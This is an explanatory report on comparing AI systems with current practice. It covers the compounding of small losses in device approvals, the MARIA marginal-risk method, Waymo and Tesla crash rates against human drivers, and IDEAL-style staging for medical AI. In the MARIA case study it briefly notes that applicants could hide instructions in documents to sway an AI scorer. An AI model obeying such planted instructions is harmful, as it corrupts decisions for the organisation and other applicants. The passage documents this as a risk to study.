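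The lack of other evidence seems more worrying than the odd predicates. HealthDay (2026) reported on a study of 1,357 authorised AI devices, which found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. A hospital can't learn from a clearance whether a device improves patients' health, or even whether it is better than a rival product.

### The arithmetic of baseline creep

Suppose a regulator allows each new system to make up to 5% more errors than the one before it. If every generation uses the whole allowance, the *n*th successor's error rate is

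*R*(*n*) = *R*(0) × 1.05ⁿ

If each successor makes 5% more errors than its predecessor, the tenth makes 63% more than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). If the original made 100 errors in 10,000 cases, the tenth successor makes 163. At Almarie and colleagues' median predicate age of 2.2 years, ten generations would take 22 years.

| Loss per generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
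| 1% | 5% more errors | 10% more errors |
| 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 5% | 28% | 63% |
| 10% | 61% | 159% |

The 63% is a worst case. Developers usually try to improve their products, and a gain in one generation can cancel a loss in another. A strict non-inferiority trial also makes large losses unlikely, since a system that is really 5% worse has only about a 2.5% chance of passing a trial with a 5% margin. But a system that is 2% worse would usually pass if the trial were big enough, and ten such losses in a row compound to 22%. There is no such limit on the total loss where nobody sets a numerical margin, as is common when regulators judge equivalence case by case.

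A smaller allowance slows the creep but requires much larger studies. For the tenth successor to stay within 5% of the original, each generation could lose only about 0.5%. The number of cases a study needs grows with the square of the precision required, so checking an allowance a tenth as large takes roughly 100 times as many cases.

It takes less work to compare every generation with the same fixed reference, such as the original system or a set error rate. With a 5% allowance, the tenth successor can then be at most 5% worse than the original, because losses can't add up across generations. However, the reference goes out of date. After 20 years, a system could be as good as the original and much worse than everything else on the market. The original may also no longer run on current machines, and a developer that has used the same test cases for years may have tuned its products to them.

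In 2018 the FDA said it intended to publish a list of devices whose predicates were more than ten years old. Such a list might encourage companies to choose newer predicates, which would make the comparisons more up to date but wouldn't stop small losses from building up. A chain of ten predicates, each two years older than the last, goes back as far as a single 20-year-old predicate and has more places for losses to occur. It would probably be better to require two comparisons, one with a fixed reference to detect gradual decline and one with the best system now in use.

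### When nobody knows the right answers

All of these calculations need an error rate, but some organisations can't tell which of their decisions were errors. Chen and colleagues designed MARIA for this situation. It covers several kinds of marginal risk, including unreliability, unfairness, security problems and cost. Because most of these can't be measured directly, they propose three kinds of indirect measure. Predictability is whether a system gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question. Capability covers benchmark scores, speed and agreement with human reviewers. "Interaction dominance" is measured through games between the two systems, such as one in which each tries to get the other to change its answer.

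Chen and colleagues tried the first two on an organisation that scores applications. Two people normally score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if their weighted totals are too far apart. Chen and colleagues asked whether an AI could replace one of the two initial reviewers. Both the AI and the human reviewers gave stable scores when they repeated the task. But the AI agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, and it may have favoured large suppliers. It also created new security problems, since an applicant could hide instructions to the AI in a document. They give no figures for these findings.

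The method is useful for finding where an AI would change an organisation's decisions, such as through a possible bias towards large suppliers. It is much weaker as evidence that the new process is safer. Consistent scores can be useless, as when a reviewer gives every application a 3. Agreement with people is also ambiguous, because an AI that avoided a common human mistake would agree with them less, and winning a persuasion game may even be a reason to worry.

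MARIA's case study also assumes that the existing process has tolerable risks and that the AI brings no new kind of risk that would overwhelm existing safeguards. Hidden instructions are that kind of risk, and the second assumption is one of the main things an organisation would want to test.

Lee and colleagues used the same approach in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They compared an AI–human pair with a human–human pair on 200 synthetic tenders. The AI–human pair's inconsistency rate was 0.2% lower, and they concluded that this pair was no worse and slightly better. If the rate is a share of tenders, 0.2% of 200 is less than half a tender. A gap that small can't show that the new process is better. Lee and colleagues would need a non-inferiority margin to show that it is no worse.

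An organisation can often make a better comparison with a small number of expert checks. Suppose the old and new processes each make a yes-or-no decision on 1,000 applications and disagree on 80. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those 920 cases can't affect the difference between their error rates. If experts examine the 80 and find that the AI was right on 50 and the old process on 30, the AI made 20 fewer errors, or 2 per 100 applications. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which experts check only critical or high-risk disagreements. To get an unbiased estimate, however, an organisation would have to check all the disagreements or a random sample of them.

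The experts would still not know how many of the other 920 decisions were wrong. They couldn't find the right answer for some decisions even with unlimited time, because nobody will ever know how a rejected project would have turned out.

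## Are self-driving cars safer, and than which drivers?

The records of self-driving cars and of human drivers cover different things, which complicates comparing their safety. "Human drivers" is also a broad comparator, which includes people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at their phones. Driving should still be one of the easier areas in which to compare AI with people, because a crash is much easier to recognise than a bad funding decision and governments have counted crashes for decades.

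Most of the evidence is about Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Companies that operate self-driving cars in the US must report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo publishes its miles in any detail. Nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for the other companies, so the claim that self-driving cars are safer is usually a claim about Waymo's cars.

### An independent count of Waymo's crashes

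The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses crash reports that companies sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, for July 2021 to December 2024. The 1,692 reports described 977 incidents, because companies often filed several reports about the same one. The researchers removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or happened while a person was driving, and two more that had no usable description, which left 736.

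The three researchers then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous brand. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, together 22% of the 736. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these 159 crashes, and 64 of the 89 happened with no human driver.

For the comparator, they used police-recorded crashes from the same urban areas and years, together with government estimates of how far people drove there. In clinical trials, this is called an external control.

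| | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

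At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance. To see how much of the gap could be luck, suppose that crashes happen independently and at a constant average rate. The number of crashes then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. With 64 crashes, the standard deviation is about 8, and a simple 95% confidence interval is

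64 ± 1.96 × √64 ≈ 48 to 80 crashes

The self-driving cars' rate is 0.97 to 1.60 crashes per million miles, which is 61% to 76% below the human rate. Teoh and colleagues used a slightly different method and got 60% to 75%. Chance hardly affects the human rate because it is based on more than 900,000 crash involvements.

The same calculation puts Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco between 10% and 60% below the human rate. Austin had too few crashes to show whether Waymo's rate was lower or higher. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 2, which gives an exact Poisson interval from 87% below the human rate to about 270% above it. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate in Austin would have been 48% below the human rate.

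The interval accounts only for chance and assumes a constant crash rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a paper on pricing insurance for these cars, treats each software release as an abrupt change in risk, and a new city may bring another. Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Because it drove 80% of its miles in 2024, the 68% figure mostly reflects that year's cars and cities.

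The interval also doesn't allow for errors in the human mileage. The government's estimate for Phoenix dropped from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024, while the number of crashes barely changed, so the human crash rate there appeared to rise sharply. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in reporting, but they checked and found that the drop made little difference to the conclusion.

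Adjusting for the mix of cities barely changes the result. Waymo drove a third of its miles in San Francisco, where human drivers had relatively few police-reported crashes, but the combined human rate gives that city a weight of only 12%. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles lowers the number of expected crashes from 203 to 192, and the reduction from 68% to 67%.

### What counts as a crash

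The two sets of records differ in at least five ways, and most of them make Waymo look worse.

| Mismatch | Without a correction, Waymo looks | What Teoh and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| People don't report many of their crashes | Worse | Kept only crashes that a reasonable person would or might report |
| Companies had to report trivial contacts | Worse | The same |
| People also drive on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile | Worse | Left out freeway crashes and miles |
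| Companies tow cars that a person would drive home | Worse, on severity | Considered why each car was towed |
| Waymo's cars often drive empty | Better, on injuries | Reported it but made no adjustment |

NHTSA estimates that people don't report 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that cause injuries. Until the rules changed in June 2025, self-driving car companies had to report nearly any physical contact. One of their records describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Companies still have stronger reasons than drivers to report crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that a company that breaks the federal rule puts its business at risk, while a driver may keep quiet to avoid a higher insurance premium.

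The correction for reporting makes an enormous difference. Using the counts in *Rise of the machines*, Waymo can look much more dangerous than a human driver or much safer:

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those left after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those a reasonable person would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
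| Only those a reasonable person would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Comparing the 372 crashes directly with police records would make Waymo's cars appear to crash nearly twice as often as people do. That comparison is plainly unfair, but it shows that the headline result depends on how three people judged several hundred short descriptions. To bring Waymo up to the human rate, they would have had to misjudge about 139 of the 308 driverless crashes they marked "no", which seems very unlikely.

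A smaller error is possible. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system), Jang (2026) had a language model answer the same question using written rules. On a sample restricted to match the one in the IIHS study, the model marked 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, while the researchers marked 21.6%. If Waymo's 64 crashes increased in the same proportion, there would be 79, and its crash rate would be 61% below the human rate.

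Teoh and colleagues believe that their count of 159 crashes is, if anything, too high, but their check doesn't show this. They looked at how often the companies' reports mentioned police involvement, and found it in 68% of the crashes marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". They take the 68% as a sign that the true level of reporting was lower than they estimated. But the "no" group is by far the largest, and 16% of its 577 crashes is about 92. Across all three groups, the police were involved in about 180 crashes, which is more than the count. This doesn't prove that the count was too low, because police may be more likely to attend a crash when a robotaxi is in it, and their involvement doesn't always lead to a crash report.

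Both studies also rely on descriptions that the companies wrote. NHTSA's point-of-contact data indicated that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but Jang's model classified only seven of them that way, apparently because it followed the company's account. Human readers could make the same mistake. This matters more for claims about who hit whom than for the total number of crashes. For example, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than people did, but that figure comes from just two crashes.

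Jang's analysis of the contact data does support it, though. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars from all companies hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers must be equal, since each such crash has one car in front and one behind. Jang compared only the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data, so the study covers companies that keep their mileage private. Without mileage, though, it can't show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

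### Freeways, tow trucks and empty cars

Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the IIHS study period, but 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened there. Excluding freeways for both makes the comparison fairer, but the result applies only to ordinary streets. The match is still imperfect. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with about 8% of the human crashes, though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Waymo probably drives more on slow streets, where crashes tend to be milder, but it also drives in dense areas, where they tend to be more frequent. Without mileage for each kind of road, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

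Towing is a poor measure of severity for these cars. In Jang's full set of 2,450 incidents, only the self-driving car was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159. Damage can't easily explain this, because the self-driving car was usually the one that was hit, often while standing still. Companies seem to collect a car whenever it can't continue by itself, for example after a knock to a sensor. When Jang counted a crash as serious if any vehicle was towed, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of the self-driving cars' serious crashes as of human drivers'. No serious reversing crashes were left when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

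Empty cars bias the comparison in Waymo's favour, because a human-driven car always has someone in it who could get hurt. In 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, its car had nobody inside. This helps explain why its rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate, a bigger gap than for crashes in general.

Jang tried to measure the effect. Among fairly serious crashes, 28.1% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 65.6% of those involving human drivers, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 43.8% and the gap shrank to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for

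(37.5 − 21.8) ÷ 37.5 ≈ 42%

of the difference in severity. This is only an estimate, because a car carrying a passenger may take different routes at different times and speeds from one on its way to a depot.

The 42% applies to how often a crash causes an injury, not to how often injury crashes happen, so it can't simply be subtracted from Waymo's 81%. The IIHS figures allow a rough adjustment. Of the 33 crashes with passengers in the Waymo, 15 caused an injury or had an unknown severity, compared with six of the 31 with an empty car. If the share had been as high for empty cars as for occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Waymo's rate would then have been 66% below the human rate counted in the same way, instead of 75%, which is still a large advantage.

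Whether to make this adjustment depends on who is asking. A passenger wants to know the risk in a car with a passenger in it. For a city, it is a benefit that an empty car has no driver to injure, unless the empty driving adds traffic. Waymo argues that its cars would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cancel their safety benefit, but this is a confusing way to put it. At its own published rates, Waymo could drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased, but only about 1.5 miles at the 35% reduction in San Francisco. A Waymo trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk doesn't remove any human-driven miles.

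### Waymo's own comparison

In September 2026 Waymo (2026) announced results covering 271 million driverless miles, up to the end of June. The percentage reduction in injury crashes is almost the same as in the IIHS study, but the rates behind it are very different:

| Crashes with any injury, per million miles | IIHS study | Waymo's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers | 1.49 | 3.77 |
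| Relative difference | 81% lower | 82% lower |
| Absolute difference | 1.21 fewer | 3.10 fewer |

Waymo's rate is higher in its own comparison because the company counts every crash with an alleged injury, including those that nobody would have reported to the police. The human rate is also higher there, mainly because Waymo adds an estimate of the injury crashes that people don't report and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

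This can matter a lot, as in San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 in the IIHS study. Adding back the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported raises the 1.27 only to about 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. The IIHS study's "San Francisco" is a whole urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo's cars mostly stayed in the much denser city during the years studied. Waymo's benchmark better matches where its cars go, and the quieter suburbs in the IIHS benchmark may be one reason the study found only a 35% reduction in total crashes there. But Waymo's benchmark also depends more on modelling choices that Waymo itself made, though the company publishes the data other researchers need to repeat the calculation.

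This disagreement can be easy to miss because the percentages, 81% and 82%, are so close. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had. If the difference were 1.21 crashes per million miles, as in the IIHS study, the total over 271 million miles would be about 328.

Counting crashes that set off an airbag avoids some of these problems, because airbags can go off even in an empty car and such crashes are hard to overlook. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, which is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the benefit. They were also in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. That estimate is based on about three crashes, when 58 were expected, so the true reduction could plausibly be between 85% and 99%.

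Neither comparison can show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers were in only about one per 45 million miles on the same types of road. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately, saying its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

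### Insurance claims and newer cars

Part of Waymo's advantage could come from the car rather than the driving. Waymo's taxis are fairly new, while the average human-driven car is older and may lack features such as automatic emergency braking. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) tested this with insurance data from Swiss Re, a large reinsurer. It counted third-party liability claims, which other people make against a car's insurer, and found nine for property damage and two for injuries over Waymo's 25.3 million driverless miles.

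| Comparator | Property-damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% lower | 92% lower |
| Cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% lower | 90% lower |

Comparing Waymo with newer human-driven cars seems to change the result very little, but that is partly because the reductions in injury claims, 92% and 90%, are both close to 100%. Waymo's injury claim rate was 8% of the rate for human-driven cars in general and 10% of the rate for newer ones, so the newer cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims per mile. That is a substantial improvement, though much smaller than Waymo's. Waymo's rate could also have been quite different by chance, since it was based on only two injury claims and one more would have raised it by half.

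Insurance claims don't depend on anyone calling the police, which removes one mismatch. But unlike crash reports, they mostly come from people who blame the other driver, so a car that others often hit could still have few claims against it. Comparing with newer cars doesn't fully control for the vehicle either, because people who own recent cars may differ in age, income and driving habits. A car from 2018 is also no longer recent, so a buyer in 2026 would want a newer comparator.

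### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla has published a much less careful comparison for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported about one crash per 6.4 million miles with Autopilot on and gave a US average of one per 700,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures mean 89% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot, a better result than Waymo's in the IIHS study.

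Someone using Autopilot has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's figures therefore compare people who have an AI system with people who may not, and can't show how safely the car would drive on its own. IIHS warns that such systems also create new risks, because supervising them is monotonous and many drivers trust them too much.

Critics have also pointed out that nearly every mismatch favours Tesla. People use Autopilot mainly on freeways, while the national average covers all roads. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while police records include many milder crashes. Teslas are newer than most American cars, and their owners differ from other drivers. Drivers can also switch Autopilot off when conditions get difficult, and the next few miles then count as human driving.

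Tesla's own figures offer a slightly better comparator. Teslas driven without Autopilot had about one crash per million miles, also below the national average, so some of the 89% must come from the cars, their owners or the way Tesla counts crashes. This comparison still mixes freeways with city streets. Tesla has since published figures for its newer supervised system that separate highways from other roads. This addresses the largest objection, but drivers still choose when to use the system.

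### Average drivers, careful drivers and buses

The average driver may be the wrong standard, even if the comparison is done perfectly. Teoh and colleagues say the average reflects how people actually drive, including when they are drunk, distracted or aggressive, rather than how well a person could drive. They consider both comparisons legitimate, and add that beating the average doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

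The average crash rate can be an easy standard to beat because a few bad drivers raise it. Suppose that 90% of drivers have 3 crashes per million miles and the other 10% have 13.6. These figures are invented to match the average of 4.06 in the IIHS study. A self-driving car that was 10% safer than average would have 3.65 crashes per million miles, which is more than 90% of drivers have. Waymo's rate of 1.28 would be lower than either group's.

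If crashes are concentrated among a minority of drivers, most people really are safer than the average driver, and they would be right to ask for a car that is more than slightly safer than that average. This complicates the common complaint, made by Slotkin (2026) in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, that people's belief that they are above-average drivers is slowing the adoption of cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. Plenty of people do overrate themselves, but most could still be safer than average.

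Waymo has a model of a better driver, one who is sober and always looking at the danger. It calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Waymo can use it only in simulations, because nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state. In a 2022 study, Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Arizona, replacing a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either its software or NIEON. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%, a much smaller advantage than the software has over the average driver on the road. The software was an old version, and Waymo has a conflict of interest because it built both the software and the comparator.

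British law sets a higher standard than the average driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would otherwise be. In 2025 the government said it would bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

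The phrase "careful and competent" resembles the wording British courts use to decide whether someone has driven carelessly, so it describes conduct more than a crash rate. No government records the crashes and miles of careful and competent drivers as a separate group. UN Regulation No. 157, an international rule for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, instead describes such a driver in numbers. When another car cuts in, this model driver takes 0.4 seconds to notice the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Engineers can then test whether a system avoids the collisions that the model driver would avoid.

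A standard based on reactions can miss what is often the most important part of careful driving, slowing down before anything has happened. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked to under 6 miles per hour before the impact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. That may well be true of an attentive driver who arrived at the same speed, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly past a school.

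Germany's ethics commission on automated driving held in its 2017 report that the state should license these systems only if they can be expected to do less harm overall than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. Unlike the strict version of the French rule for trains and trams, this allows a car to cause some new kinds of accident as long as it prevents more of the old ones. That seems sensible for a government trying to reduce the number of injuries, but a regulator that checks only the total could miss a group that becomes worse off. In the IIHS study, crashes with cyclists were the only type for which Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers', by 19%. There were only three such crashes, so this was probably chance. In Waymo's much larger dataset, its cars had 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists, nine against an expected 65.

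All of these standards compare one car with another. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues that cities should compare driverless taxis with public transport instead, and cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit passengers. By that estimate, driverless cars would have to cut deaths by 90% to match buses or trains. The article also lists harms that crash rates leave out, such as robotaxis blocking emergency vehicles or passing stopped school buses.

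Public transport is a fair comparator for a city deciding where to spend money or road space, or for a passenger who could choose between it and a robotaxi. It isn't much use to someone going home after the last train, who might otherwise ride with a tired taxi driver or a drunk friend. Ideally, researchers would find out what each trip replaced. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers would probably be the best single comparator for a robotaxi, but according to Waymo, nobody publishes those drivers' crashes and miles in enough detail.

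### Whether to wait for a better car

If self-driving cars are only slightly safer than the average driver, a government could allow them now or wait until they improve. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argued against waiting. They modelled hundreds of possible futures in which the US allowed the cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. In most futures, allowing them at 10% saved more lives over the short term. Over several decades, waiting never saved more lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

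Self-driving cars save some lives even when they are only slightly safer than people, and experience on the road helps developers improve them sooner. Allowing them early can save lives even if it doesn't speed up their improvement. Suppose that 40,000 people a year die on the roads and that self-driving cars drive a quarter of all miles. Cars that are 10% safer than average would save 1,000 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 9,000. If the better cars are ten years away whatever the government does, allowing the weaker ones now would save 10,000 lives in the meantime.

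The benefit of deploying early depends largely on whether it delays the later improvement. In the same example, suppose that a few terrible early crashes turned the public against the technology and delayed the better cars by two years. The delay would lead to 8,000 more deaths a year, or 16,000 in total, which is more than the number of lives the early start had saved. Such a reaction is quite possible. Teoh and colleagues note that single crashes were enough to end Uber's programme, after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

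Another reply is that it matters who dies, as well as how many. The people whom a 10% safer car would kill may be pedestrians who never agreed to take part, and some of them would have been safe around human drivers. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, has argued that a good average safety record shouldn't excuse a company whose car drives negligently or moves risk onto vulnerable people. A human driver who runs a red light can't defend it by pointing to years of safe driving.

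The head of a group representing US state road-safety offices complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. This is a fair point against demanding perfection, but it doesn't settle how much better than average a car should be. Regulators can also require a company to fix a dangerous fault without banning a fleet that is saving lives overall.

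For Waymo in its current cities, the choice between 10% and 75% matters much less than it did in 2017. Its reductions are far above 10% on every measure with enough data, and some are above 75%. The choice matters more for companies that are just starting, and for Waymo when it moves to freeways or snowy cities. Teoh and colleagues want the US government to require every company to report its driverless miles by month and location, because reading crash descriptions one at a time won't work for much larger fleets. Until that happens, people outside a new company may not be able to tell whether its cars are 10% safer than the average driver or 10% more dangerous.

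## At what stage of development is a comparison fair?

Researchers can compare a new product with current practice too early, while its makers are still fixing basic faults, or too late, after most buyers already have it. Surgeons have had this problem for decades and developed a framework called IDEAL to deal with it. Several proposals on testing medical AI now use IDEAL as their model.

### Why surgeons couldn't copy drug trials

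Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* that the testing path designed for drugs often doesn't suit surgery, for three reasons. Surgeons keep changing a new operation as they learn from their first patients, whereas a drug company settles a pill's formula before a large trial, so every patient takes the same thing. An operation's results also depend on who performs it. Finally, many surgeons and patients have strong views about which treatment is better and don't want to leave the choice to chance.

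Preferences can spoil a trial even after people have agreed to join it. *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis* (Cook, 2009) describes a trial of surgery for slipped discs in the lower back. Only 60% of the patients assigned to surgery had it, and 45% of those assigned to other care had it too. If the operation helped everyone equally, comparing the groups as assigned would have shown only 15% of its effect (0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15).

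Surgeons also face weaker rules than drug companies, so they can adopt an operation on little evidence. Keyhole removal of the gallbladder spread so fast that much of the profession was already convinced by the time researchers ran randomised trials. Another popular operation, tying off an artery in the chest, lasted about 20 years before two small trials found it no better than a sham operation. Cook cites audits in which randomised trials supported half of the treatments in internal medicine but a quarter or less of those in surgery.

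Buxton's law, named after the health economist Martin Buxton, is that "it is always too early [for rigorous evaluation] until suddenly it's too late". While an operation is still changing, its inventors can dismiss a bad result because it concerns an old version. Once the operation has settled, the surgeons who use it often believe in it and think it wrong to give half their patients something else, so a trial can't recruit. Meanwhile, patients may be harmed. Olivier, Elliott and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation*, give vaginal mesh and metal-on-metal hip replacements as examples of products that became widespread before anyone recognised their risks.

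### The IDEAL stages

IDEAL stands for Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. A group of surgeons and researchers published it in 2009, and a later version for devices added a stage 0 for work before the first patient. The table draws on the summaries in Ota, Smith and colleagues (2020), *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*, and Bolton, Aruparayil and colleagues (2024), *No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation*. IDEAL deals more with study designs than with comparators, so most of the fair comparisons in the table are inferences from each stage's purpose.

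| Stage | Purpose | Typical study | Fair comparison | To settle before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Preclinical | See if the idea works outside patients | Simulators, animals or cadavers | The existing method on the same test | Is it safe enough to try on a person? |
| 1. Idea | Show that it can be done | Reports on fewer than ten selected patients | None, except with what usually happens to such patients | Is it feasible? |
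| 2a. Development | Improve the procedure | A few surgeons record every case in order | Each version with the one before | Have the major changes stopped? |
| 2b. Exploration | See how it works in more hands | Many patients at several hospitals, sometimes with a small randomised trial | A provisional one with standard treatment, to plan the main trial | What exactly is the procedure, and who should get it? |
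| 3. Assessment | Find out whether it is better | A large randomised trial | The best current treatment | Should hospitals adopt it? |
| 4. Long-term study | Find rare and late harms | A registry of all patients | Hospitals with each other and with the trial's results | Nothing, as monitoring continues |

A comparison at stage 0 can be fair if the claim is modest. Ota and colleagues describe a preclinical study that compared computer-assisted and manual planning of brain biopsies. The study could show which method produced better plans, but not whether those plans would improve patients' outcomes.

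At stage 2a the main job is to record what changed. *Minimally Invasive transCervical oEsophagectomy (MICE) for oesophageal cancer* describes how Dutch surgeons were developing a way to remove the oesophagus through the neck. They assessed every operation on a form covering its four phases, noting any changes and what to improve next time. They wanted a technique stable enough for other surgeons to copy.

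Comparing a new operation with standard treatment at this stage could be unfair in either direction. The operation may look worse than it will eventually be because it is unfinished, or better because its inventors are unusually skilled and have picked the patients most likely to benefit. Nobody can tell from the result which error is larger.

The decisive comparison therefore comes at stage 3. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation* (Richards, Cousins and colleagues, 2024) describes this stage as typically a randomised trial of the "now stabilised" procedure against standard treatment. If surgeons changed the operation substantially during the trial, the result would be an average over several versions, including some that surgeons no longer perform.

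The American physician Thomas Chalmers argued against waiting and for randomising from the very first patient. He reasoned that the first people to have a new operation can't be properly informed about it, because so little is known, and that randomisation at least gives each of them a chance of getting the better treatment. Other researchers reply that surgeons need time to refine the procedure first. Cook notes that an early trial and a later one can complement each other, which seems right as long as people don't treat the early result as final.

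IDEAL doesn't fully escape Buxton's law either. Wilson, Boaden and Harvey (2015), in *Plans to accelerate innovation in health systems are less than IDEAL*, describe stage 3 as the point when an innovation is "gaining wide acceptance", which is when doctors become reluctant to randomise. Hirst, Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Tailoring study design to each stage of surgical innovation*, try to deal with this by treating the earlier stages as preparation for the trial. If surgeons agree at stage 2b on what the procedure is and who should have it, the trial can start before they make up their minds about its merits.

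### Adapting the stages to AI

Surgeons' experience with a new operation grows one patient at a time, so IDEAL could describe its stages partly by numbers of patients, from single figures at stage 1 to "many" at stage 2b. This measure doesn't work for AI, because a developer can train an algorithm on millions of old scans before any clinician has used it. By patient numbers alone, that algorithm would seem ready for the final stages.

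Saini, Jassar and colleagues (2026), in *From scanner to scalpel*, therefore reject fixed patient counts in IDEAL-AI, their version of the framework for medical AI. They would judge an AI's stage by its intended use and risk, the variety of hospitals and scanners, how stable the model is, and whether researchers have tested it on old records, silently on current patients or in live use. The number of patients depends on how common the disease is and how precise the answer needs to be. For example, to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 points either way, researchers need around 138 people who have the disease:

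1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

That means testing about 280 people in a clinic where half the patients have the disease. It would mean testing about 17,000 in the Swedish breast-screening trial, where about 8 women in 1,000 turned out to have cancer.

AI developers have often skipped the stage between tests on old records and a large trial, in which a few clinicians start using the system with real patients. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers these early live studies of AI that advises clinicians. Their results depend heavily on the clinicians involved, who may overlook the advice, misunderstand it or trust it too much. Saini and colleagues recommend that clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's advice, where feasible. This also gives researchers a useful comparison at this stage between each clinician's decisions before and after seeing the advice.

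Live use needs more caution when the AI guides an operation. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) points out that doctors can often catch a wrong diagnosis, but if an AI misleads a surgeon into cutting the bile duct, the surgeon can't undo the cut. The paper places DECIDE-AI at stages 1 and 2a, while Saini and colleagues place it at 2a and 2b (Development and Exploration), so the surgical stages evidently don't fit AI exactly.

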